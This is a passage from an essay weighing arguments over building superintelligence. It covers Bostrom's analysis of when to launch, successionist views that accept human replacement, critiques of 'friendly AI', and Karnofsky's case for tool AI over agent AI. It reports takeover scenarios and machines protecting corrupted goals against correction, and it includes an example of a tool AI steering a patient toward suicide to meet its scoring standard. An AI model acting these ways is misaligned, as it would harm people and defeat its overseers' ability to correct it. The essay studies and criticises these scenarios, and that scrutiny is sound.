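Häggström objects that Bostrom looks almost entirely at how long and how well people live and hardly at what they want. He cares about future generations himself, and thinks most people's wishes go well beyond their own well-being. He doubts that the average person would name 95%, 20% or even 1% if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 would be worth taking for the chance to live to 1,000. He expects them to think the question absurd. Neither he nor Bostrom has a survey showing whether people would accept Bostrom's bargain. Häggström considers it paternalistic to reply that people are confused about what they really want, and he rejects that reply when it would mean accepting a 95% chance that everyone dies.

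Bostrom considers what people want for others. An old person who would gain from an early launch may prefer a later one for the sake of a grandchild. But young people may want an earlier launch for the sake of their parents and grandparents, so he thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. That is plausible for love within families, but not for the wish that humanity should continue, because everyone who holds it wants a safer launch. When critics raised this online, Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes, and said that they belonged in an analysis of existential risk that he had put off.

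Even a weak wish of this kind can make a large difference. In the worked case, the best launch date for people now alive is 9.4 years away and gives them an average of 910 years. If they would give up a tenth of that for the sake of future generations, they could wait almost 20 years, and the risk of extinction at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%. In the person-affecting calculation, the average falls steeply if launch comes too early but fairly slowly if it comes too late, so people can make humanity much safer while giving up only a modest amount themselves.

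Another critic imagined earlier generations applying the same reasoning. Everyone alive in 1800 was going to die too. If someone had offered them a device with a one-in-five chance of making them all live for centuries and a four-in-five chance of killing them all, using it would have raised their life expectancy. If they had used it and died, nobody alive today would have been born. On a strict person-affecting view, that would have wronged only the people it killed. People who find this hard to believe have a reason to give future generations at least some weight.

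Bostrom explores the person-affecting view without endorsing it, which he told his critics is common practice in philosophy. He also told them that the view may be one part of a more plausible position. And he thinks governments act more as if they care about their present citizens than as if they care equally about everyone who might ever live. This is a fair defence of studying the question, but a government that cares mainly about its present citizens can still care a great deal about whether its country exists in a hundred years.

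Häggström is more worried about how readers will use the paper. Bostrom says he is adopting only one perspective, which Häggström calls a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions while others act on them. Häggström holds him responsible for publishing this analysis first and leaving the one about future generations for later. He fears the paper will encourage policymakers, or company heads such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who already want to move fast. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

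Bostrom warns that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly designed pause could backfire and partly because nobody has full control over the date. But he writes in the paper's opening summary that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting", which is hard to reconcile with his reply that the simplest threshold does not show what risk is acceptable. In the copy on his website, he also writes that it "becomes clear" that people will live longer on average if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, while in the copy he posted to an online forum, this only "becomes plausible". "Plausible" is the better word, because the conclusion depends on an undiscovered cure for ageing and an unmeasured rate of progress in safety.

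## The case for machine successors

Bostrom's calculations treat a launch that kills everyone as a total loss. Successionists disagree, because they think the machines left behind could matter as much as people do, or more. They would build a self-improving AI even if it took control away from humanity, and some would build it even if humanity died out.

### From mind children to worthy successors

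The roboticist Hans Moravec expected robot-run corporations to overrun humanity eventually and take its resources. Muehlhauser and Bostrom report his suggestion that the prospect might be more attractive if we thought of these robots as our "mind children". The AI researcher Hugo de Garis used the name "Cosmists" for people who want to build godlike machines despite the danger to humanity, and "Terrans" for those who would stop them. He expected the two sides to go to war.

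In 2000 Yudkowsky asked what people should do if they knew that any superintelligence would exterminate them. He thought humanity might still share the goal of building one. "Dying in the creation of something better strikes me as significantly less pointless", he wrote, than dying of old age or in a war fought with nanotechnology. He much preferred Apotheosis, in which people survive and grow. He assumed that the successor would be better, which is the hardest part to establish.

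The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who received the Turing Award in 2025, is the most eminent recent defender of machine successors. In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he said that human understanding and consciousness could go on "without meat humans". A year later, the writer David A. Price asked him whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity. In extracts printed in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton replied that there was nothing sacred about human DNA. If people were really holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he said, "I think it would be OK". The headline of Landymore's follow-up article, *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, overstates Sutton's view, since he accepted extinction conditionally and did not say he hoped for it.

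In September 2025 Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium in New York on creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch now carrying it, and asked whether AI might carry it further. Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism, a movement to develop AI as fast as possible, has written that the movement "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". A researcher from a major AI company told Vox that it would be fine if no humans survived, because AIs had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. But we wouldn't say that a dead population had survived because a library kept its writing.

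It is hard to tell how common these views are. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the symposium, but their attendance does not show that they hold these views. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, told Price that few people hold such beliefs but that they are very influential.

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Even if the universe tended towards greater intelligence, that would not make the result good, since evolution has produced parasites as well as eyes. Supporters of machine successors therefore need a moral argument, and they offer two. One is impartiality, the view that what matters is how good lives are, whichever species lives them. The other is convergence, the claim that a mind that reasons well enough will discover what is right and do it.

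### Better lives, whoever lives them

The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) makes the argument from impartiality. He assumes that people will be able to make artificial minds that match natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness and the capacity for love. He also assumes that human failings such as cruelty will be comparatively easy to leave out. Resources are finite, and the land and energy that keep a person alive could give an artificial being a better life. Once that is possible, he argues, people should arrange their own extinction so that the resources go to their successors.

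Shiller starts from the common judgement that it is wrong to adopt a policy that makes future lives much worse for a small gain today, even if the policy also changes who is born. By the same reasoning, he says, people should choose much better future lives over ordinary ones when they would have to sacrifice comparatively little themselves. Unlike the argument in *Astronomical Waste*, this one can persuade people who see no reason to add more people to the world.

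Some people object that struggle and failure give human life its depth. Shiller replies that designers could give the successors whatever limitations are best for them, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had the ideal amount of misery. Others would rather improve humans than replace them, but Shiller expects starting from scratch to be easier and points out that even perfected humans would need food and space. His answer to people who value variety is that artificial minds could differ from one another far more than humans do, and that a few small human communities could remain.

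That last concession undermines the case for extinction. Suppose the Earth could support ten billion people whose lives score 5 each, or fifty billion artificial beings whose lives score 9 each. The totals are 50 billion and 450 billion. Keeping ten million humans would use a thousandth of the resources and lower the second total only to about 449.6 billion. In space, the loss could be even smaller. Häggström's *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) quotes a compromise from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that would use a hundred billion galaxies to produce as much pleasure as possible and keep the Milky Way for people and their descendants. Impartiality may be a reason to create successors, but it gives almost no reason to get rid of the last humans. Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* makes the milder claim that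 creating such beings could make our own lives more meaningful.

Shiller compares attachment to humanity with bias in favour of one's own race or sex. The comparison is weak while the successors don't exist, because racism wrongs existing people, whereas never making the successors wrongs no one. The comparison would be much stronger once they existed.

### Killing and replacing

If a doctor killed a patient and spent the savings on helping a couple have a happier child, the child's happiness would not excuse the killing. The same objection applies to a machine takeover, however good the machines' lives would be. According to Price, the people he calls "cheerful apocalyptics" answer that silicon and biology are just different materials, and that biological consciousness is worth no more than digital consciousness. Even if that is true, a takeover would still wrong humans, just as the doctor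 wrongs the patient even though the patient and the child have equal worth.

Shiller avoids this objection by ruling out force and suicide. He imagines humanity dying out over several generations, each smaller than the last, in the company of its artificial offspring. Nobody would lose the right to have children. But humanity probably wouldn't die out under these rules. If 99% of people stopped having children and the remaining 80 million grew by 1% a year, there would be eight billion people again in less than 500 years. Voluntary extinction therefore requires nearly everyone in each generation to agree. Not having children would also be a large sacrifice for people who badly want them, and Shiller's principle applies only when the sacrifice is comparatively small.

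Asked about AIs wiping people out, Sutton compares AIs to children and asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did wrong. Moravec makes a similar comparison, and Muehlhauser and Bostrom reply that not everyone would call it a happy family when the children kill and eat their parents. The machines also might not see themselves as our children. Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, suggests that humans came to care for their parents because old people passed on knowledge, and thinks artificial beings may owe their makers no special loyalty.

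### Does better reasoning bring better morals?

If convergence is true, a superintelligence will be a worthy successor even if nobody designs it to be one. In 2000, Yudkowsky called intelligence "the essence of morality". He pointed out that people discover moral arguments by thinking, and that almost everyone in the past, including his younger self, had lacked arguments that now seemed decisive to him. He expected that at least as many remained undiscovered. This is a good reason to doubt that today's morals are final, but a mind could discover what is right and still not care about it.

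Immanuel Kant's ethics offers a way to close that gap, because Kant thought that acting wrongly was a failure of reason. Someone who borrows money on a false promise, for example, relies on other people to keep their promises and could not consistently want everyone to make false promises too. Chalmers reasoned that if Kant is right that a fully rational being is fully moral, and if rationality increases with intelligence, an explosion of intelligence will bring an explosion of morality. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, names Christine Korsgaard as perhaps the best defender of the Kantian view. He also cites Allan Gibbard's objection that a Caligula who wanted as much suffering as possible could be perfectly consistent, since he would be glad if everyone else became a torturer too.

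Petersen therefore also argues from the difficulty of stating a goal. A machine told to make as many paperclips as possible has to know whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips in a world with no paper left. Nobody could write down all the answers in advance, so the machine has to learn what its goal is. But learning needs a standard of correctness, and any such standard seems to be the machine's real goal already. Petersen's solution is for the machine to adjust its beliefs and goals until they cohere, much as people do when they work out what they want from life.

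A coherent planner has to count on its future self to carry out its plans. Since software can copy itself, Petersen sees no sharp line between a machine's future self and its descendants, and expects the machine to treat both as continuing one project. He thinks it will also see its makers as earlier participants in that project, so a machine built to make paperclips will ask why its makers wanted them and make useful ones. Because the makers' goals are connected to other people's, he expects the machine to end up trying to reconcile everyone's goals, and he thinks this is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

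The last steps are the weakest. Easy copying blurs the line between copies of a machine, but not between the machine and a stranger. The machine could also study its makers' wishes to learn what "paperclip" means without adopting any of their other aims. Petersen himself gives only about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical, because every step has to hold. For example, six independent steps that are each 82% likely have a joint probability of about 30%. He also makes an exception for machines with goals simple enough to write down.

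Even a 30% chance would raise the probability of friendliness from 50% to 65% if designers could otherwise make a friendly machine half the time. That is a large improvement, but it falls short of the 80% needed with the scores of +100 and −400 used earlier. It also doesn't help successionists much, because a machine that took everyone's goals into account would find that most people want humanity to continue.

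### Clever minds with bad goals

The orthogonality thesis is the standard reply to convergence. Muehlhauser and Bostrom argue that a mind can search for the best means to any end, so how well it searches does not determine which end it pursues. They add that it is easy to find people who are clever and immoral, or unintelligent and thoroughly decent.

Müller and Michael Cannon objected in 2021 that this reply uses "intelligence" in two senses. Turning the world into paperclips requires only skill at reaching a goal. But a superintelligence is supposed to surpass people in nearly every field, including ethics, so it ought to realise that its goal is bad. Häggström answers that a superintelligence could understand ethics without caring about it. A machine whose only goal is to win at the board game Go might work out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, and do it anyway to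 improve its chances. Like Bostrom, he expects such a machine to protect its final goal.

Häggström concedes that this is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable goal of that kind, which believers in convergence deny. He thinks moral truth would change the machine's goal only if an objective morality exists, any sufficiently intelligent mind can discover it, and any such mind that discovers it will act on it. If each condition independently had a one-in-two chance of being true, the chance of all three would be one in eight. Even if all three were true, people might not survive. If pleasure is all that matters, the machine ought to turn human brains into something that produces more of it. A successionist could call that the right outcome, but someone relying on convergence to keep people safe could not.

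The orthogonality thesis establishes at most that clever minds with terrible goals are possible, not that they are likely. A typewriter can produce any string of letters, but most typed pages are not gibberish because typists choose which keys to press. The goals of real machines similarly depend on how people make them. Muehlhauser and Bostrom warn that an arbitrary goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, might be easier to specify than human values. That concern applies to goals that programmers write out. Language models learn from human writing, which may make human-like goals more likely, or may only teach the models to sound as if they had them. Häggström also allows for a middle case, in which reflection leads every machine to one of a limited number of goals. Designers would then have to start the machine close to a good one.

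Leaving a machine's morals to its intelligence is safe only if intelligence is nearly certain to lead to good morals, so the mere possibility that it won't is a sufficient objection to that policy. But this possibility doesn't show that disaster is the normal result of building a superintelligence. That claim requires evidence about how machines acquire their goals.

### A successor worth having

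Even people willing to be replaced have to care what replaces them. Muehlhauser and Bostrom point out that it would take hard work to ensure the result was worth more than masses of computers evaluating the Riemann hypothesis. Page wanted to "let the best minds win", but the most powerful mind would win a struggle for control, and it may not be better in any other way.

This reply raises another problem for anyone who accepts extinction. Designers who could give a machine goals good enough to make it a worthy heir could probably also get it to leave existing people alone, and the heirs would lose little by doing so. If the designers could not do that, there would be little reason to trust that the heir was worthy.

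Successionists don't have to want a universe filled with one valuable thing. A commenter on *Alignment and succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of replacing every human with a copy of Claude 3 Opus, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024. But if the copies felt nothing, nobody would be left to enjoy the world. A successful takeover would not be evidence that the machines were conscious.

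Shiller argues that if artificial parts can do the work of neurons, beings made of them could act as people do, and there would be considerable pressure to conclude that they had experiences too. This argument is stronger for a close copy of a brain than for a language model, which learned to describe feelings from people who had them and might describe them even if it had none. Shiller calls it "very reasonable" to doubt that we could ever know whether we had created artificial minds. But he warns opponents not to rely on this doubt alone, because a better understanding of the mind might remove it and leave them without an answer to his moral argument.

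In the example with totals of 50 billion and 450 billion, replacing humanity has the higher expected value if the chance that the successors are conscious is above one in nine. But people could also wait and learn more. At the Stern Review's background risk of 0.1% a year, waiting ten years would carry about a 1% chance of extinction. If research during those years raised the chance of making conscious successors from 50% to 55%, the overall chance of success would rise from 50% to about 54%. An impartial successionist who expected such progress should therefore reject Verdon's advice to develop AI as fast as possible.

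## The case for refusing on principle

Safety research could not win over everyone who opposes superintelligence. Some opponents would refuse to build it only until someone shows it is safe, and others, such as the computer scientist Bill Joy, would give up the technology because of the harm it could do. But some critics would refuse even if *p*, the chance that the machine is friendly, were 100%. They think that life under a benevolent superintelligence would be worse than it sounds, or that creating one would be wrong.

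### A kind master

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if computers ever took control, people would survive only as long as the computers allowed it, and with luck might be kept as pets. In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that people should dread even being kept as pets.

He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom. On this theory, one agent dominates another if it can arbitrarily interfere in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the agent to respect the other's interests as the other sees them. A slave whose owner lets him go wherever he likes is still unfree, because the owner could change his mind.

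Laws interfere with people all the time, but citizens of a working democracy can contest them and, as a last resort, overthrow the government. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. Sparrow takes this premise from the people he criticises, who worry so much about making the machine friendly because they expect that only its own wishes would restrain it.

Sparrow argues that people would not be free even if the machine acted like a civil service, asking them what they want and then carrying it out, because they could not dismiss it if it stopped asking. A guarantee from its designers that it will never want to harm people would not be enough either, he thinks, because it would still be able to. People would be free only if it were unable to turn against them, and he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. Fixing its motives forever would also make permanent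 any mistake in its idea of what is good for people.

This test may be too strict. An army could overthrow the elected government it serves, and citizens of stable democracies rely on the soldiers not wanting to. But a coup needs thousands of soldiers to cooperate, and civilians can strike or resist. A superintelligence might need nobody's cooperation, which would give it far more power over people than any army has.

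Even under Yudkowsky's Sysop, which would prevent killing and coercion but otherwise let people run their own lives, people would have no final say over the rules. If nine-tenths of humanity voted to change a rule and the Sysop obeyed, a majority could order it to let them persecute everyone else. If it refused, people would not be governing themselves on that question. Constitutions also restrain majorities, but people can amend them.

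Someone could accept all this and still want the machine. Disease isn't an agent, so it doesn't dominate anyone in Pettit's sense, but it can end every choice a person has. The parents of a dying child might reasonably prefer living under a machine's power to losing the child. Sparrow allows that people should perhaps agree to become an AI's pets in some circumstances, though he calls the prospect a "threat rather than promise". That concession makes the loss of freedom a very serious harm to weigh against the benefits, rather than an absolute reason to refuse.

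### Can a machine finish ethics?

A machine entrusted with people's welfare should at least know what is good for them. In their 2011 New Atlantis article *The Problem with ‘Friendly’ Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman argued that no amount of computing power would give a machine this knowledge. To guarantee that it acted ethically, its makers would first have to know which ethical system is best, and philosophers have disagreed about that for more than two thousand years.

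Yudkowsky defines a friendly machine as one that does what people ask, causes no involuntary pain, death or bodily alteration, and tries to prevent these harms. Critics test this definition with the example of a robot looking after a child who asks for ice cream. Granting the request seems harmless, but too much fat and sugar is unhealthy, and so is too little fat. The child may not have had dinner, or may be so sad that nothing else will help. If the child takes the ice cream without asking, the robot has to decide whether to intervene and how much force to use.

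In a harder case, an armed robot sees someone about to shoot another person and can stop the gunman only by shooting first. Someone will die whatever the robot does. The gunman might be a police officer, or the intended victim might be a scientist who says he has a cure for cancer and has clearly gone mad. More computing power could help the robot predict the outcomes, but the robot would still have to decide how much each one matters. Keiper and Schulman conclude that "moral reasoning will always be essential but unfinished."

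Some technology enthusiasts share this doubt. A speaker whose remarks appear on the website of the Foresight Institute, which promotes advanced technologies, described Friendly AI research as an attempt to redo moral philosophy from scratch and get it right this time. He did not object to the attempt but thought it silly to expect a solution.

Keiper and Schulman ask for more certainty than people normally require. Parents leave their children with babysitters who have no complete theory of ethics. A machine could likewise follow its programmers' rules, ask when unsure and avoid doing anything drastic. In 2001 Yudkowsky wanted such a machine to learn what its programmers had intended, so he did not expect them to solve ethics first.

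A mistake by a machine that steers the world could affect everyone, not just one family, as a babysitter's mistake would. People might also stop arguing about moral questions if a superintelligence always had an answer. If these questions will never be settled, people need to be able to change their minds and live by different answers. This is a good reason to want a machine that leaves such questions to them, but it doesn't show that nobody should build a superintelligence.

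Keiper and Schulman also doubt that a machine could understand why people long for liberty unless it had longings of its own. They quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that only living things have needs, and that needs are what turn objects into goals. A doctor can relieve a pain she has never felt, so a machine might be able to serve people well without sharing their longings, though it would be harder to call it a friend.

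They are less fair to Goertzel's AI Nanny, which they treat as a machine that would know better than people what was best for them. Goertzel wanted it only to hold back smarter machines for a time, but its surveillance of everyone would still seriously reduce people's liberty.

### What would be left to do

Keiper and Schulman describe two futures in which machines do all the hard work. In one, people devote themselves to art, gardening and religion. In the other, they become idle consumers like the passengers in the film *WALL-E*, and lose even the energy to enjoy their pleasures properly. Keiper and Schulman think either future would deform human life, which combines basic wants with high aspirations.

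The New Atlantis introduces an essay by the political scientist Charles Rubin that discusses Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, about a robot uprising. According to the introduction, the uprising only makes obvious a problem between people and robots that would have existed even if the robots had worked exactly as designed. Jokes about "robot overlords" have an edge because people are uneasy about what they will have left to do.

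The philosopher Nicholas Agar's *Humanity's End* (2010) opposes "radical enhancement", which means raising human abilities far beyond what is now possible. Agar argues that some experiences and ways of living are valuable to members of one species but not another. Someone who became posthuman might therefore lose much of what had made their life worth living, even if the posthuman was perfectly content. In the same way, a father might refuse a pill that would make him stop loving his children and love a different family instead, even though he would be happy after taking it.

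Agar's argument is stronger against transforming people than against building a superintelligence. If human achievements have a value for humans that doesn't depend on what other beings can do, a machine that does everything better need not spoil them. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and people still play chess and watch one another play. A friendly machine could cure diseases and leave people recognisably human, so the argument gives people a reason to refuse the unlimited mental growth that Yudkowsky called Apotheosis, but not the cures.

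In *What Is the Good of Transhumanism?*, Rubin asks what this new power would be for. People who could become anything would still have to decide what is worth becoming, and in changing their nature they might lose the needs and attachments by which they now judge. But nobody needs a complete account of the good life to know that dementia is bad. Like Agar's argument, Rubin's question is hardest to answer for those who promise open-ended transformation.

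In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom considers what people would do in a "solved world", where nothing needs human effort. People who lost paid work would still have plenty of other things to do, but Bostrom goes further than most critics and argues that technology could also remove the practical reasons for many of those. People would not need to exercise if a drug kept them just as fit, or to study if a machine could put the knowledge straight into their brains. A robot might even look after children better than their parents could.

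Bostrom answers that life could still contain great pleasure, rich experience and activities done for their own sake. People could also set themselves artificial purposes, as they do in games. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but has chosen a goal that requires using a club. Some aims also require a particular person's own effort. For example, if a woman promises a dying friend that she will look after his garden herself, a robot cannot keep that promise for her.

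These answers address boredom better than they address the wish to be needed. A cancer researcher wants to save people who would otherwise die, and she can't do that by playing a game. Still, she would hardly want people to keep getting cancer so that she could stay useful. Ending serious need would take away this kind of purpose, which would be a real loss, but that is a poor reason to preserve the need.

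Bostrom's simplest model from 2026 gives a rough idea of how much worse life would have to become to outweigh the extra years. If success raised people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, they would still gain overall unless each year became less than a thirty-fifth as good. If success raised it only to 60 years, they would lose overall if their quality of life fell by more than a third. The objection from meaning therefore has more weight if the machine brings idleness without much longer life. Someone who thinks a good life needs a certain shape, with an end, will reject this calculation altogether, because it treats extra years as interchangeable.

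### Limits and the given

Religious critics object both to the wish to escape the human condition and to particular losses that escaping it might bring. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a Vatican note on artificial and human intelligence approved by Pope Francis, welcomes technology as part of human collaboration with God. It mentions the hope that AI will surpass human intellect and help bring about "super-longevity", and warns against turning to AI as an "Other" greater than humanity with which to share existence and responsibilities. The note calls this idolatry and argues that, because people made the machine, they would be worshipping themselves and becoming enslaved to their own work.

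The note also holds that a human being is a unity of body and soul, and accuses transhumanists of treating the body as an obstacle. On its account, intelligence belongs to the whole person, including the ability to love and to seek the truth, while a machine only performs functions, however intelligent it appears. If so, no machine could be a worthy successor to humanity, and only people can be morally responsible.

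Pope Leo XIV returned to the subject in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching). He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's encyclical *Rerum Novarum*, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). He distinguishes transhumanism from posthumanism, whose more radical proponents look forward to people merging with machines and humanity surpassing itself in a new stage of evolution.

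The National Catholic Register's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’* points out that Leo begins his criticism with the claim that limits are essential to human identity and experience, rather than with the belief that God made people in his own image. People who do not share his faith can therefore consider the argument too. Without limits such as our vulnerability to harm, for example, courage would mean little.

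The difficulty is in saying which limits people should keep. Short sight is a limit, and so was the danger of dying from smallpox. Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, in remarks published by the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development (2026), a Vatican department, said that people should be deeply grateful for the medical care that new technologies make possible, but he objected to a "mystique" that makes overcoming every limit the ultimate ideal. The distinction between these attitudes is reasonable, but it does not show where doctors should stop. If it is right to treat heart disease at 80, it is hard to see why it would be wrong to prevent the ageing that causes it, especially if people would still be mortal and have bodies.

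The charge of contempt for the body is fair against people who want to upload their minds and leave their bodies behind, but less fair against someone who wants to cure ageing so she can keep walking, eating and dancing. The warning about idolatry concerns how people treat a machine, and they could use one to design medicines without worshipping it. But it would be hard to keep thinking of a superintelligence as a tool if it ran the world and was always right.

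Not all religious believers refuse enhancement. *On the Magnificence of Humanity*, a Christian transhumanist response to Pope Leo's encyclical, treats it as an invitation to ask what new technologies will do to uplift "the least among us". By that standard, it would matter a great deal whether a superintelligence's cures reached the poor.

### An ideal with a history

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres object to the ideal's origins and to what its pursuit does to people now. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism (an early, libertarian form of it), singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, introduces their 2024 paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The paper traces much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence, AI that could do any intellectual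 task a person can, to the twentieth-century eugenics movement.

Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises their history of eugenics as two waves. In the first, eugenicists tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children, and governments sterilised people by force. The second grew up around genetic technology, and its supporters expected parents to choose improvements themselves. The environmental group Globaia's guide to the paper dates the word "transhumanism" to 1957. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised it, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

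That is good evidence of a historical connection, but an idea's origin does not refute it. Doctors have learned useful things from colleagues with terrible opinions. The first wave was so wrong because governments used force against people they had falsely ranked as inferior. A machine that cured malaria for everyone who wanted a cure would not force anyone or rank anyone as inferior.

The history of eugenics is still a good reason to be wary of ranking minds. Eugenicists judged people by a supposed general intelligence, and successionists who would "let the best minds win" again treat intelligence as the basis for a right to rule or survive. In *Disabling Intelligences*, an essay on a book about the legacy of eugenics in AI, Quinn (2026) calls the question of whether machines will make humans inferior "hyperbolic". The Vatican also refuses to place human and machine intelligence on one scale.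 Someone can share this suspicion and still want a superintelligence, as long as its makers do not assume that a more capable being matters more.

Critics of the acronym also say it groups together people who disagree about what it is supposed to explain. Yudkowsky, a transhumanist and rationalist, now argues that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die. Verdon, whose accelerationism Gebru and Torres connect with the same tradition, wants to develop AI as fast as possible. Many effective altruists give money to malaria charities and have no interest in living forever. The Globaia guide itself notes that not everyone linked to these ideologies holds all the views it describes, and that many people working on AI do not know how close they are to these ideologies. The label may help historians trace who influenced whom, but it cannot show that a particular argument is bad.

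Gebru's complaint about present harms does not depend on the history. According to TIME, she and her colleagues study the industry's reliance on poorly paid and insecure workers, many of them in the Global South, and she thinks talk of sentient machines helps to hide them. These workers label data and check what AI systems produce. They are harmed whether or not the companies succeed, and future cures do not excuse underpaying people today. But companies could pay these workers properly and keep building, so this is an objection to how they build.

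Gebru and Torres want researchers to build testable systems for well-defined tasks instead of a machine meant to do everything. This alternative is practical, and it would appeal even to someone who rejected their historical account, provided such systems could deliver most of the benefits.

### If everyone chose it

If everyone alive understood what a friendly superintelligence would do and freely agreed to build it, the comparison with eugenics would be much weaker, because nobody would be forced into anything. Workers might still complain about their pay, and successionists would still have to defend their ranking of minds.

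Agar's objection would also weaken, because adults may give up things they value for things they want more. Those who preferred a harder life could decline the machine's help, but that is different from having no help available. A sailor who can call for rescue at any moment is less alone at sea than one who can't, even if she never calls. People who wanted to face real need might no longer be able to.

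The Vatican's objection would still apply in full if everyone freely chose to have the machine, because the choice would still be idolatry. For people who do not share the Church's beliefs, the argument from human limits could be a reason to vote against the machine, but it would be a weaker reason to stop everyone else from having it once they had all decided they wanted it.

Sparrow's objection would still apply, in a different form, if people voted to give a superintelligence power over them. A man who freely sells himself into slavery is still a slave, because his owner now has power over him. Voters would keep their freedom if they could switch the machine off whenever they changed their minds, but otherwise their later votes would not really count.

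Children born after the vote would have had no say in it. Every generation inherits laws it did not make, but usually the people who made those laws die and the young can change them. If a superintelligence cured ageing, about 93% of the voters would still be alive a century later, assuming the yearly death rate of 0.07% in Bostrom's model, and neither they nor their children could reverse the decision.

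## Whether the benefits need a machine that improves itself

If nobody could reverse the launch of a superintelligence, people would want to know whether they could get its benefits some other way. Those who argue for building one mostly compare it with the world as it is. In Bostrom's analogy, a heart patient has to choose between risky surgery and an early death. A real patient would also ask whether drugs might work and, if they did, would accept much less risk from surgery.

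This question concerns the fifth premise of the case for building superintelligence, that people could do nothing better with the same effort. Supporters want cures, wealth and protection from other dangers. Self-improvement is only a means to these, and its one advantage over other means is speed.

### What speed costs

Engineers usually test one aircraft before they design the next. A machine that redesigned itself a hundred times in a week would leave people no time to test each version, so they might see only the last one. Its goals would have to survive every redesign. If one redesign introduced a bad goal, the machine would have a reason to protect that goal, and people might be unable to correct the mistake.

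Even small risks add up over many redesigns. Suppose each redesign has a 1% chance of corrupting the machine's goals. The chance that the goals survive 100 redesigns is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If people inspected every version and caught nine faults in ten, the goals' chance of surviving would be about 90%. This calculation treats each redesign as equally risky and leaves out the machine's own efforts to keep its goals, which might help.

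If each inspection took a month, all 100 would take more than eight years. At today's rate of 62 million deaths a year, about 520 million people would die in that time, and an earlier launch might have saved many of them. But cutting the chance of corrupted goals from 63% to 10% would save about 4.3 billion lives on average, assuming that corrupted goals would kill everyone.

At that rate, a year's delay leads to the deaths of at most 0.8% of everyone alive. Someone who counts only these deaths should accept no more than 0.8 percentage points of extra risk to get the machine a year sooner, or about eight points to get it ten years sooner. The true limits are lower, because a safer route would save some of these people too.

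A superintelligence might also be unable to save them all in time. New treatments have to go through long clinical trials and then take more time to reach patients around the world. Bostrom gives this as a reason to doubt that AI short of superintelligence would cut death rates quickly, but trials would also delay a superintelligence's treatments unless it could predict their effects well enough to replace them. If finding a drug takes four years and testing it takes eight, a machine that found the drug instantly would shorten the wait by only a third.

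### A machine that only gives advice

In 2012 the charity evaluator GiveWell declined to recommend the Singularity Institute to donors. Its co-executive director, Holden Karnofsky, argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that the institute was encouraging people to build the wrong kind of machine. Even if the institute had a formal argument that its machine would be friendly, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked it, he would still put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can try them out and learn from the results.

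Karnofsky preferred a "tool" to an agent. An agent works out which action would best serve its goal and then takes it, whereas a tool does the same calculation and shows the user the result. For example, Google Maps scores the possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes it can ask for another, and the program has no goal that would lead it to trick the driver into accepting the first. He thought a tool could be far more intelligent than people and could even improve itself, as long as the process stopped after a set number of rounds and produced another tool.

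Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, read a draft and conceded that the institute had written no clear answer to the argument about tools. The institute later replied that a safe tool would involve many of the same design problems as a safe agent. A tool has to choose which plans to show and how to explain them, so it needs some standard for a good answer. Suppose the standard rewards cheap plans and accurate predictions, and a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool might answer that the patient will certainly die soon. If the patient then killed themselves in despair, the disease would be gone at no cost and the prediction would have come true.

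People might also be unable to check the advice. If a tool claimed that a certain DNA sequence would produce a protein that cures cancer, nobody could confirm this by studying the sequence. But doctors don't have to follow the reasoning behind a drug, because they can test it on cells, then on animals and then on a few volunteers. Those tests give them the feedback Karnofsky wanted. A plan for reorganising the whole world can't be tested this way, so a tool's advice would be much safer to use for finding cures than for running governments.

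The institute also doubted that software would naturally remain a tool. Cars adjust their own fuel mix and trading programs place orders in microseconds, because asking a person each time would be too slow. It was right about this. The leading companies now build agents, although Karnofsky thought that tools should be the default picture of advanced AI. This preference is a reason to doubt that companies would choose the safer route, but it doesn't mean that tools couldn't find the cures.

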